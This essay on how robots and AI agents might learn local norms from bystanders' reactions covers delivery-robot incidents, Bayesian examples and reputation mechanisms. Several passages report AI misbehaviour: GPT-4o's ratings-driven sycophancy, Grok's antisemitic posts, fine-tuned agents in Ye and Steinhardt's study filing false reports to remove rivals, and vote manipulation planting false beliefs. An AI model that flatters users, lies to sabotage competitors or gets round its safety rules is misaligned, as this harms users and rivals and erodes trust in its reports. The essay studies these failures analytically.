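The robots' own expressions could add to the confusion. When a car hit a robot in May, the robot's screen showed heart-shaped eyes, according to a witness in 6abc's *Delivery robot has run-in with driver in Center City Philadelphia* (2026). A bystander who sees such an apparently affectionate response might reasonably conclude that hitting the robot does no harm.

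Philadelphians also have a reputation for attacking robots. One resident told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a company should assume two robots a year will end up in the river. This is an empirical expectation, not a normative one. Sauertieg notes that most of the robots get through the city unharmed.

### Counting people instead of blockings

The last two explanations in the table are the hardest to separate, because Marvin's campaign is itself a claim that the robots should not be there. Separating them requires knowing how many other people share her view. The robot's record of blockings can help only if it counts how many different people block the robot, rather than how many times it is blocked.

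Suppose the robot passes 1,000 people. In a neighbourhood that widely objects to robots, one passer-by in 200 would block it, and elsewhere one in 5,000 would. The robot should then expect five blockers in the first kind of neighbourhood and 0.2 in the second. (These rates are invented.) If people decide independently, the odds that the neighbourhood widely objects change as follows after *k* different people have blocked the robot:

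*new odds = old odds × 25^k × e^(−4.8)*

Here 25 is the ratio between the two rates and 4.8 is the difference between the expected numbers of blockers. One blocker divides the odds by about five, because widespread objection should have produced more, while five different blockers multiply the odds by about 80,000. A robot that met Marvin five times and counted her as five people would therefore become almost certain of a norm when its evidence was against one.

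The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. Most people in the Athens metro who minded an offence did nothing about it, and blocking a robot takes several minutes and may now lead to arrest. If only one person in 2,000 would block a robot even where most people object, a single blocker nearly doubles the odds instead of cutting them. Nobody seems to have measured these rates.

To count distinct people, a robot also has to recognise them, and bystanders may object to face recognition on a public pavement more than to the robot itself. An employee who watched recordings of a few incidents in which the robot was blocked could notice that the same woman appeared in all of them, without the company building a database of faces.

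Marvin's arrest makes later evidence harder to interpret. If people stop blocking robots after October 2026, they may have accepted the machines or they may be afraid of the police, and a learner that ignored the arrest could mistake that fear for acceptance.

The arrest was also a public sanction, and a robot could draw the wrong lesson from it. An agent like those of Vinitsky and colleagues would record that the group punishes people who block robots. But Marvin had blocked robots for months without trouble from the police, who arrested her only after she refused their orders. They may have been punishing the refusal more than the blocking. Police also don't always take the robot's side, and in Cologne they seized one over alleged inappropriate behaviour, according to Daily Tribune's *Rogue bot* (2026).

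It would have been much easier to ask Marvin why she objected. She was eager to explain herself, and a robot with a microphone and a language model, or an employee talking through a loudspeaker, could have learned her reasons within a minute. She objects to the robot because it does a courier's job, so no improvement in its driving would satisfy her. Its cameras cannot detect that reason, and only the company or the city can change what job the robot does.

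The robot doesn't have to settle on an explanation before it acts. Waiting briefly, then backing away and taking another street, works reasonably well under all four explanations. The robot gets past someone who is merely in the way and stops bothering someone who objects to it. The detour might take no longer than the few minutes Marvin usually held a robot up. The company can work out the reason later, with more evidence than one robot has.

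### A police operation in Arizona

Stopping is a sensible response to a person in the way but a poor one to an order to leave. In June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot rolled into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, where officers were investigating a possible weapons incident. They repeatedly ordered it to turn around, according to Prada (2026), in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*. It was still there when they used a flashbang, a device that stuns people with light and noise. Police finally contacted DoorDash, which sent a technician to take the robot away in a truck. (Prada dates the incident to 15 June, while a report of 24 June places it in that same week.)

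DoorDash said afterwards that the robot had behaved as designed, stopping and waiting while the police worked. Prada describes video of the robot trying to roll through the secured area. Both accounts may be true if they describe different moments.

A human courier would have understood the officers immediately, since they gave their order in words and had obvious authority to give it. It is unclear whether the robot detected the shouting, and it evidently could not act on it. Police used the flashbang on the window of a house, according to NBC News' *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026), so it was not a reaction to the robot. A robot that treated loud noises as disapproval would have taken the explosion as a rebuke and ignored the officers' order.

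DoorDash sent a technician, which suggests that nobody could drive the robot out remotely or that the company thought it unsafe to try. Prada mentions no change to the robot afterwards. DoorDash says the robot worked as designed, so the company presumably found nothing to fix.

There is a good case for handling police cordons with a programmed rule, because they are too rare and dangerous for a robot to learn about by trial and error, and the correct behaviour hardly varies from town to town. DoorDash could give the police a number to call that makes a robot retreat, or teach its robots a hand signal that means "go back". Learning from bystanders' reactions is more useful for customs that differ from one street to the next.

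### Burned taxis and traffic cones

Sometimes people react when it is too late for a machine to comply. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people set fire to several driverless taxis operated by Waymo. The company withdrew its cars from downtown and suspended service there. It said it did not believe its cars had been singled out, and that they had simply been there during the protests.

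If Waymo was right, the fires were hardly a sanction, and they contained almost no information about how people think a taxi should drive. But protesters may instead have seen the cars as a large company's property, as material for a barricade, or as cameras whose recordings could end up with the police. Each explanation would call for a different change, but keeping the cars away deals with all of them, so Waymo could act before it knew which was true.

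The cars could have done little. Waymo's driverless taxis stop to avoid hitting people, so a crowd can hold one in place by standing around it. The company's remote staff can send guidance to a stuck car, but they can't guide a surrounded car out without endangering someone. The car has to leave before the crowd surrounds it, or stay out of the area entirely. In Los Angeles, people at the company made that decision, and they changed where the cars went without changing how they behaved.

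An earlier protest in San Francisco targeted driverless cars directly. In 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled them with traffic cones in dozens of incidents over a few months, according to the University of Washington. A car would stay frozen until someone removed the cone. Its sensors could detect only the cone, not that the group was protesting against the use of the city as a testing ground.

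Safe Street Rebel's own statements are much better evidence than the timing of the cones for whether the activists objected to bad driving or to the whole experiment. Either objection would have been a reason to expect more cones that summer. Connecticut Public (2023) reported that in August a driverless car sank into wet cement at a construction site, and nearly a dozen others stalled after a concert and blocked the streets. A company that looked at the timing might therefore have taken the cones for complaints about driving. In the same month, California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to run their taxis around the clock, so the activists' disapproval coincided with official approval.

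### Funerals, places of worship and protests

There are few reports of delivery robots, drones or driverless cars intruding on funerals or religious services, and the courier at the Alabama funeral was human. What follows about mourners and congregations is therefore mainly inferred from the experiments with people. Robots have encountered protesters more often, in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Philadelphia.

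A robot should expect few rebukes at a funeral. Passengers in Athens kept quiet partly because they feared retaliation. Mourners have a further reason to keep quiet, because confronting an intruder would disturb the service even more. Their silence is therefore probably even weaker evidence of approval than silence on a station platform.

A first offence at a funeral also cannot be undone. In NormGym, a newcomer that breaks the rule early can use the lesson for the rest of its visit. A family buries a father only once, so whatever a robot learns from interrupting the funeral can help only other families, and it may be wrong for them. If the Alabama driver had been one of a fleet of robots that pooled their experience, the mourners' laughter would have made every robot in the fleet a little more likely to interrupt later eulogies.

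A robot there should therefore rely more on caution than on learning. Unlike other intruders, it can contact someone inside. If a robot had stopped at the side door in Alabama and messaged Sarah, she could have come out to fetch her order or asked it to wait. A robot that sees rows of quiet people facing a speaker can wait at the door without being sure it is at a funeral, because if the event is a sales meeting, it loses only a minute or two.

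A congregation gives a robot more opportunity to learn. It meets regularly, its members know one another, and it usually has a leader whom the robot or its company can ask. If the robot makes a mistake one week, it can do better the next. Working out how far each rule extends is difficult, because a religious group's rules may apply only to its members or only on its premises.

Muslims who are fasting during Ramadan do not eat or drink in daylight. A robot that watched people outside a mosque might wrongly infer that nobody should carry food along that street at noon, though the fast does not bind an office worker across the road who has ordered lunch. By contrast, a mosque's rule against shoes on its prayer carpet applies to visitors too, and worshippers would probably not want a robot's dirty wheels on it either.

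To find these boundaries, the robot would need to note where each reaction happened and who it was aimed at. If people object when a robot enters the courtyard but ignore it on the pavement outside, the rule probably ends at the gate. In the courtyard calculation, the robot considered only whether a rule existed. It could instead compare a rule for members, a rule for everyone on the premises and a rule for the whole street. The glare at the tourist would count against the members-only rule, but it would not help the robot choose between the other two, because the tourist was inside the courtyard.

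Some places of worship have invited robots in. Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced an android called Mindar in 2019 to deliver sermons. Worshippers who accept Mindar are responding to a machine that the temple chose for a religious purpose, so a delivery robot should not infer from their tolerance that it may enter to deliver food.

At a protest, people react much more openly, but different groups may punish opposite behaviours. Suppose a robot reaches a march and stops. Demonstrators may be glad that it has stopped, their opponents may want it to push through, and the police may order it to leave. If ten demonstrators cheer and ten opponents jeer, a robot that scores each cheer as +1 and each jeer as −1 gets an average of zero, the same as on a street where nobody cares. If the demonstrators outnumber their opponents, the robot will learn the demonstrators' preference as if it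 were a local norm.

The robot would have to tell the groups apart, as with the mourners and office workers who shared a courtyard. Uniforms would help it identify the police, and banners would help it identify some of the demonstrators. Even if it knew what each side wanted, it could not satisfy them all. It would usually do best to turn back before it reaches the crowd, because people on any side are least likely to punish that.

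People's behavior at a protest is also a poor guide to what they accept on other days. Demonstrators sit down in the road because it is normally not allowed. A robot that concluded from this that sitting in the road is acceptable would be wrong the next day. It should store what it learns at a protest separately from its ordinary rules for the same street.

To do that, it has to recognise a protest, and a small protest may not look like one. Marvin's protest involved a demonstrator who wanted the robot to stop, police who wanted it to go on and a crowd of onlookers, but most of the time a camera would have shown only a woman standing on a pavement. A company can look up the route of a planned march and keep its robots away, but it could not have known about Marvin's protest in advance, because she decided on it when she came out of her flu-shot appointment and saw the robot.

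## Hostile and manipulative sanctions: from Tay to competing AI agents

Carolyn Marvin blocked robots in Philadelphia and was happy to explain why, but other reactions can mislead a machine, sometimes on purpose. Someone who hates robots may shout at one whatever it does. Members of a campaign may agree to punish or praise an agent until it changes. A rival company, or its AI agent, may report a competitor to get rid of it. People may also sincerely enforce an unjust norm, for example by jeering at a delivery robot whenever it serves customers of one ethnic group.

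Shouts from someone who hates robots reveal nothing about local rules, so a learner should ignore them. A coordinated campaign can make one person's opinion look like a thousand people's. A rival's accusation may be true, but the rival has a reason to make it even if it is false. When neighbours jeer at a robot for serving certain customers, a learner is right to infer a norm but should not obey it. Asking these neighbours privately would not help, because they sincerely support the norm, unlike people who enforce a norm they privately reject.

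### Campaigns and praise

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability it had overlooked. It did not explain the vulnerability, so the case is better evidence that public chatbots attract such attacks than of how a learner might resist them.

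A chatbot can also pick up abusive language without any campaign. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The company said outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Approval can mislead a learner even when everyone means well. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change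 had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The users who clicked thumbs-up were probably giving their honest opinion, since people often like being agreed with. But they were rating only what the model did for them. If ChatGPT encourages somebody to send an angry letter, the person who receives it can't rate ChatGPT's response. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small bias in their ratings could affect many people who never rated anything.

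Some users abuse ratings deliberately. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that one ordinary user's votes could cause lasting changes in a model that everyone shares, such as giving it false beliefs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for getting round its safety rules.

### Ten shouts from one person

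The robot at the edge of the courtyard can allow for hostile bystanders if it has some idea of how common they are. As before, it starts with a probability of 0.2 that a rule forbids crossing during a ceremony. An ordinary bystander objects to a crossing with probability 0.4 if the rule holds and 0.05 if it doesn't. Now suppose that 30% of bystanders hate robots and would shout at any robot with probability 0.8, rule or no rule. (All these numbers are invented.) The robot crosses, and someone shouts:

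*P(shout | rule) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52*

*P(shout | no rule) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275*

The shout therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.9 instead of 8, and the robot's estimate rises to 0.32 instead of 0.67.

Suppose the robot crosses ten times and the same man shouts every time. An ordinary person would shout all ten times about once in 10,000 cases even if the rule holds, but a robot-hater would do so about once in nine. The robot can now be more than 99.9% sure that the man hates robots. His shouts multiply the odds of a rule by only 1.002, so the robot's estimate of the probability of a rule ends at 0.20, where it started. Each shout after the first lowers that estimate, because it makes hostility a better explanation for all the shouts.

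| What the robot observes | Estimate if it assumes nobody is hostile | Estimate if 30% may be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| One shout | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Two shouts from the same person | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Ten shouts from the same person | above 0.99 | 0.20 |
| One shout each from three people | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| One shout each from ten people | above 0.99 | 0.99 |

Shouts from independent people add up as evidence of a rule, but the robot must also count the people who say nothing. If six out of twenty people shout, its estimated probability that a rule exists falls to 0.03, because it would expect about ten shouts if there were a rule and only five or six, mostly from robot-haters, if there weren't.

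Online, unlike in a courtyard, one person can easily pass for ten. Suppose the delivery company puts a code on the robot that lets anyone report it by phone, and one robot-hater complains from ten accounts. A robot that counts these as ten people will put the probability of a rule at 0.99, when the evidence supports only 0.20. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

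AI makes convincing fake identities much cheaper to create. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that one operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and writing style. Older detection methods would miss these personas because they look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. Counting only local people's complaints might not help either. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) suggests that operators could design personas to look like members of a particular community, although it expects that effective campaigns will still need real people with local connections. Both papers mostly describe what could happen rather than what has happened.

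Fake accounts also make honest complaints less useful. If the robot thinks there is even a 1% chance that one person controls all ten accounts and would have complained from each of them anyway, ten complaints only raise its estimate that the rule holds from 0.20 to 0.22. Even if the rule holds, ten independent people would all complain only about once in 700 cases, so a single faker is the more likely explanation, and the robot would discount the complaints just as much if they came from ten real mourners.

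### Agents that report their competitors

A rival has a motive to punish even an agent that it doesn't dislike. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this with language models that competed in three simulated markets for 15 rounds:

- In the advertising game, 16 to 64 agents promoted products on a social network, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked best.
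- In the chatbot game, two agents at a time answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer.
- In the fishing game, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that could hold 3,000 fish, and too large a catch could destroy the stock for everyone.

From the start, the agents knew the norms, such as not making deceptive claims about a product, and they could report one another for violations. Under the simplest enforcement mechanism, any report against an agent removed it, and it earned nothing from then on.

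Half the agents in each game were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of these by *fine-tuning* a model, or training it further, on bad advice and insecure computer code. Neither was related to the games or to reporting, and the agents received the same instructions to follow the norms as the others. They still broke the norms more often than the well-behaved agents. In the advertising and chatbot games, a much larger share of their reports was also false, and the mechanism removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. Some of these agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because it sold a competing product.

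Every agent could see which others had been removed. A newcomer that took each removal as a sign of a broken norm would have learned very little in these two games, because obeying the norms hardly protected an agent from removal. An agent like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, which learns to punish whatever the group punishes, might even have helped remove others.

The claim that misaligned agents filed false reports "without being told to" needs a qualification for the chatbot game. Agents rarely reported anyone in early trials, so the researchers reminded all of them to think about improving their position on the leaderboard and about whether their last opponent had broken a norm. The reminder may have suggested using reports to move up the leaderboard, but the well-behaved agents got the same reminder and abused reports much less. The misaligned agents also filed false reports in the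 advertising game, which had no such reminder.

In the fishing game, the fine-tuned agents mostly told the truth. An agent that overfishes harms everyone else on the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real culprits, whereas in the other two games a false report against any competitor can win customers. A rival's sanction can therefore be good evidence if the rival would gain little from a false one. Human observers also seem to consider the punisher's motives, since participants in Radkani and colleagues' study learned less from a punishment by the target's competitor than from one by the target's ally.

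Agents whose instructions made them aggressive did not show this honesty. When the researchers told a model to win at all costs, without mentioning reports, it accused others indiscriminately in the fishing game, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much like the first after the same fine-tuning. The number of competitors did not clearly affect how often agents lied. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that lying may benefit agents whenever the mechanism allows it, or that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition.

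### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four mechanisms that are harder to abuse. In *Checked*, a very small language model examines the target's recent actions and removes the target only if the report looks justified. A liar loses nothing when the checker rejects a report, so it can try again in the next round. *Backfire* removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report, which deters liars but punishes honest mistakes just as harshly.

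*RepVote* gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

*reputation = (2 + confirmed reports) / (3 + confirmed reports + rejected reports)*

A new agent starts with a reputation of 0.67. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the checker examines the target once that score reaches 0.67. One report from a new agent is therefore enough, but an agent with a record of false reports needs other agents to report the same target. An agent can exploit this system by offsetting each false report with two true ones.

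*EscRepVote* closes this loophole with penalties that grow. An agent's first rejected report counts three times, its second six times and its third nine times:

*reputation = (2 + confirmed reports) / (3 + confirmed reports + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + rejected reports))*

An agent with ten confirmed and five rejected reports has a reputation of 0.67 under RepVote, the same as a new agent, but only 0.21 under EscRepVote. Out of 300 reports, an agent could file 100 false ones under RepVote before dropping below its starting reputation, but only nine under EscRepVote.

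The table shows how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The last column covers all 12 settings, which pair each of the three games with each of four kinds of misaligned agent.

| Mechanism | Advertising, fine-tuned agents | Chatbots, fine-tuned agents | Fishing, fine-tuned agents | Chatbots, agents told to misuse reports | Worst of 12 settings |
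|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

Backfire does best against agents that lie constantly, because those agents soon get themselves removed. But when fine-tuned agents compete as chatbots, it does worse than chance. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, which makes it the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. Small differences between scores mean little, since EscRepVote averaged 2.76 over eight runs of the advertising game but 3.40 over four runs in a separate test with the same penalties.

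EscRepVote can also be unfair to honest reporters. An agent whose reports are right 95% of the time would have a reputation of 0.44 after 300 reports, below the 0.67 that a new agent starts with. The simulations were probably too short for this to matter. The simulated agents also could not open new accounts. On a real platform, a reporter could do so to reset a damaged reputation, and a careful liar would probably think of this sooner than an honest reporter.

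### Trusting some sources more than others

Reputations can also protect a learner directly. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a program to recognise abusive messages from labels that simulated users supplied. With honest users, its error rate was 4%. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. Discarding individual labels that looked wrong reduced it to 19%, and also considering each user's whole record reduced it to 12%.

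The best method threw away a lot of good data, since only 54% of the labels it flagged were bad. It also raised the error rate from 21% with no defence to 28% when trolls submitted only subtle abuse and labelled it all safe.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and make use of hostile teachers. Their program learns a reward function from people's choices between two behaviours, together with a trust value for each person:

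*P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−trust × (reward of A − reward of B)))*

If a person's trust value is zero, their choices are random and the program ignores them. If it is negative, they consistently prefer the worse behaviour, so the program learns from the opposite of what they choose. The choices alone don't show which side is right, because reversing every reward and every trust value would fit them equally well. The method therefore depends on reliable people outnumbering hostile ones. In synthetic tests where they did, it got the direction right about 99% of the time.

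That condition is dangerous where most people enforce an unjust norm. Suppose seven of a street's ten regulars jeer when the robot serves customers of one ethnic group, and the other three object when it drives past those customers. The method would probably treat the seven as reliable and the three as hostile. It would then count the objections from the three as further evidence that the robot should drive past.

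Schemes that count people also need proof that each account belongs to a different person. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger identity checks but note that millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents may need anonymity to speak safely. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously.

### Checking how people treat each other

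In the courtyard, the robot can watch whether people object when a human crosses. Someone who hates robots has no special reason to glare at a tourist, so a glare at a tourist still makes the odds of a rule against crossing eight times higher. It is better evidence than shouts at the robot from three people. If nobody minds when tourists cross, the people shouting probably object to the robot rather than to crossing.

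The same comparison can expose some kinds of discrimination. If bystanders rebuke couriers from one ethnic group for waiting in a doorway but leave other couriers alone, they are reacting to who is waiting, so a robot should not conclude that waiting there is wrong.

Some legitimate norms apply only to machines. Matplotlib accepts code from people that it would refuse from an AI agent, and mourners might welcome a late guest but not a late robot. A robot that heeded only the objections people also make to humans would ignore these norms. It would also ignore Marvin, who doesn't object to human couriers and wants the robots gone for the couriers' sake.

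### Fixed limits and human review

Designers can decide in advance what disapproval is allowed to change. They might let it affect where a robot waits, how fast it drives and how much room it leaves, but never whom it serves. This protects customers even if everyone on the street sincerely wants the robot to turn them away. Designers could also let reactions make a robot more careful but never less careful. Under that rule, the robot could not have learned to interrupt eulogies from the mourners' laughter in Alabama.

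If a robot can only become more careful, a few people who shout at it often enough could drive it off a street, which would hurt residents who rely on deliveries. Fixed limits also depend on the judgement of the people who write them. A designer who doesn't know a community may fix a limit that its members have good reason to change.

Human reviewers can notice what a count of shouts leaves out, such as the words shouted, but they need the power to stop a change. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to give such doubts more weight.

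Review is also slow and expensive, and a remote reviewer may not reach a complaint made at a funeral until the funeral is over. Reputations can reduce the work. In 8 of the 12 settings that Ye and Steinhardt tested, EscRepVote needed less checking than a system that checks every report. Ju and colleagues suggest asking helpful users to deal with trolls, as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandals.

But hostile users can volunteer too. On the social network X, volunteers write and rate Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the system's algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. Hostile raters could make it fail completely if they made up 5 to 20% of all raters, depending on how polarised the rest were. A coordinated group could also suppress the helpful notes it targeted while leaving the others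 almost untouched, which would make the attack hard to notice.

### When the angry person is right

The most serious problem with discounting anger is that some angry people have a just complaint that few others share. Suppose a delivery robot parks every day at the foot of a ramp, and one of the 20 people who pass it each day uses a wheelchair. She shouts at the robot ten days in a row. Under the courtyard calculation, the probability that she hates robots would be close to 1, and the robot would learn nothing about the ramp. If the robot also counted the 19 people who walked past in silence on a single day, the probability that it was breaking a rule would be below 0.001.

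The calculation fails because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to notice the problem, and that ordinary people with a real grievance don't keep shouting. Someone the robot blocks every day has good reason to shout every day. The robot could allow for this by assuming that another 10% of people would shout with probability 0.8 wherever there is a rule, but rarely otherwise. Even then, her ten shouts would raise its estimate only from 0.20 to 0.25.

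Organising might not help her either. If she and other wheelchair users all complained in the same week, in similar words, they would look like a coordinated campaign. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots movements also come in bursts and are hard to distinguish from fake ones. They add that people may falsely accuse real users of being bots to discredit them.

It would be better to check what she says. If she shouts that the robot is blocking the ramp, its camera can show whether that is true, no matter how angry she is or how many people or fake accounts agree with her. The checker in EscRepVote does something similar, but it compares a target's actions with a list of norms it already has. If that list didn't mention ramps, the checker would reject her reports, and each rejection would make her next report count for less. A camera also can't settle an objection like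 Marvin's.

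## Proposals for deciding whose disapproval counts

A camera can confirm that a robot is blocking a ramp, but somebody has to decide whether blocking ramps is wrong and whether a woman shouting about it deserves an answer. One kind of proposal would give AI agents community-controlled institutions to consult, whose rulings community members would enforce with their own disapproval. In the other kind, already in use, AI companies publish documents that rank the people a model deals with and specify how much weight each gets.

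### Why people punish the same things

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue for institutions in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They build on a 2012 model by the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. The model is meant to explain why ordinary people punish, and why they punish the same things. Most theories of norms focus instead on why people obey, but self-interested people will obey any rule that others reliably enforce.

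Suppose a courier gains 4 points by cutting across a courtyard during a funeral and loses 1 point for each rebuke. Five of the ten mourners rebuke people who cross, and the other five rebuke people who squeeze past the family on the long way round. The courier loses 5 points to rebukes on either route, so the 4-point gain makes the short one better. If the funeral director announces that nobody may cross, and all ten mourners then rebuke only those who do, the courier loses 10 points by crossing and goes round instead. The announcement changes the courier's route by getting the mourners to object to the same thing, without making them any angrier.

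The director in this example acts as a *classification institution*, a body or practice that settles which behaviours are punishable in a group. It doesn't need the power to enforce its rulings. As Hadfield explains in *Alignment is social* (2025), a source is authoritative only because people know that everyone else will look to it when deciding what to punish. In a small group, the institution may just be conversation, such as colleagues discussing whether it was all right to leave the milk out, as long as the talk settles into a predictable pattern. As a group grows and its members differ more, talk leaves more disputes unresolved, and people start to want elders, a chief or a court to settle them.

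Researchers still disagree about why people bother to punish. People may have an innate taste for it, fear punishment for standing by, or want to show that they still support the group's rules so that the rules don't collapse. The last two explanations require only self-interest, so they could also apply to software agents.

An institution can coordinate punishment only if it has what Hadfield and Weingast call legal attributes, which include stability, generality, clarity, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. If the funeral director kept changing the rule, exempted friends or gave reasons that nobody could follow, the mourners could not predict what the others would rebuke, and each would go back to rebuking whatever they disliked. Legal philosophers value similar properties as parts of the rule of law, but in the model they matter because they keep people punishing together. These attributes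 also let a group change a rule without disorder, as when a legislature makes seatbelts compulsory and drivers adjust.

### What an agent would consult

In one of the essay's examples, an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, with instructions that cover price, quality and reliability. A local politician urges it to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. The agent cannot tell from the message whether local people would see compliance as a courtesy or as corruption.

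Some existing services could help with parts of this problem. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, could certify how an agent behaves and withdraw the certificate if it misbehaves. Reputation networks like those of online marketplaces could record how agents treat their trading partners. Registries that hold digital fingerprints of known child abuse images could list other material that a community has rejected, such as lessons that parents and teachers don't want an AI tutor to use. None of these services can be used to decide whether the politician's message is acceptable, since nobody has seen it before.

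Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose *Model Specification Institutions*. A citizens' assembly, expert panel or jury would write a document that sets out how agents should behave in some area of life. Democratic procedures would determine who serves on this body, whereas AI developers now choose whom to ask when they collect public views. The institution would then produce examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, along with a reward model, a program that scores how well behaviour fits the document. It would also support an online service that agents could consult during a task. The service could pass a hard case to a human jury or predict the jury's verdict, and juries would regularly decide real cases to keep the predictions accurate.

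Developers could train an agent on the examples or with the reward model, or teach it to reason from the document itself. Suppose a retailers' association adopts a rule against giving in to political pressure. An agent could probably work out for itself that the rule covers the politician's message. If the politician instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent would have a reason to query the service, because the message might be pressure or a fair warning.

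The agent also needs to be able to learn an unknown community's norms. The essay describes such a community by a classification *C* of actions as permissible or not, a pattern *σ* of responses to violations, and the behaviour *π\** that results when everyone acts on *C* and *σ*. The agent keeps a probability for each possible combination of the three and updates it as it observes reactions and rulings. Its total reward is its task reward minus the sanctions it can expect.

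An agent with this reward could do well by breaking rules when nobody is looking. The essay therefore adds a measure of *normative compliance*, which ignores whether anyone noticed:

*sanction regret = punishable actions the agent takes − punishable actions under π\**

Sanction regret gives less weight to later actions. A robot that crosses a courtyard unseen by the mourners there receives no penalty, but its sanction regret rises by one. The measure still misses some failures, since a robot that never leaves the depot has no sanction regret. Normative competence would detect that failure because it compares an agent's overall reward with that of a fully informed but otherwise identical agent. The essay reports no trial of either measure or of a Model Specification Institution.

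### Chieftains, apples and bananas

An agent that consults institutions must first learn which ones its group heeds. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, tested this skill in a simulated village called Skymeadow. In each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everybody should harvest. The villagers follow fixed scripts and criticise one another aloud. The researchers tell a newcomer, run by the language model GPT-4, to "be a good citizen".

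This earlier module helps a newcomer choose actions, whereas the modules in the community debate rewrote the newcomer's messages. It compares whether the community would criticise an action with whether each chieftain would, and gives more weight to the chieftains who match the community. If each mismatch halves a chieftain's weight, three in a row reduce it to an eighth.

In the first experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the villagers all picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. With one villager present, the newcomer wrongly picked apples, more often when there were more kinds of fruit. Sarkar and colleagues consider this reasonable, because one villager is hardly a consensus. With five villagers, the newcomer almost stopped picking apples, while a newcomer without the module kept picking many of them.

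In the second experiment, several chieftains competed, and the villagers all followed the one who called for apples. Apples made up at least 90% of what the newcomer with the module harvested in every setting. The newcomer without the module often failed to settle on apples, especially when few villagers could criticise it.

A published transcript from the village shows why it helps to watch what people do as well as listen to them. The chieftain calls for apples, and four characters object that the elders taught them to value a diverse harvest. All four then pick bananas. A newcomer that relied on what they said would have wrongly concluded that the group wanted variety rather than uniformity.

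The task was also easy because the villagers never disagreed and a critic might name the chieftain whom the offender had ignored. In a real crowd, most people say nothing, and those who speak seldom mention whose rules they are enforcing. The researchers told the agents that the village does better if everyone harvests the same fruit, but did not simulate this benefit, so the results cannot show whether the village gained anything. They also ran each setting only three times.

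### People who are not principals

Company documents start with whose orders a model should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It defines a *principal* as someone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. The principals are Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should usually trust them in that order, though not unconditionally. Other people, other AI agents, documents and search results in a conversation are non-principals.

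A bystander's anger is therefore not an instruction to Claude. If a user shares an email that contains orders, Claude should treat the orders as information, and the definition of a principal implies the same for a bystander's orders. Bystanders' interests still count, however. When Claude negotiates for someone, Askell and colleagues want it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

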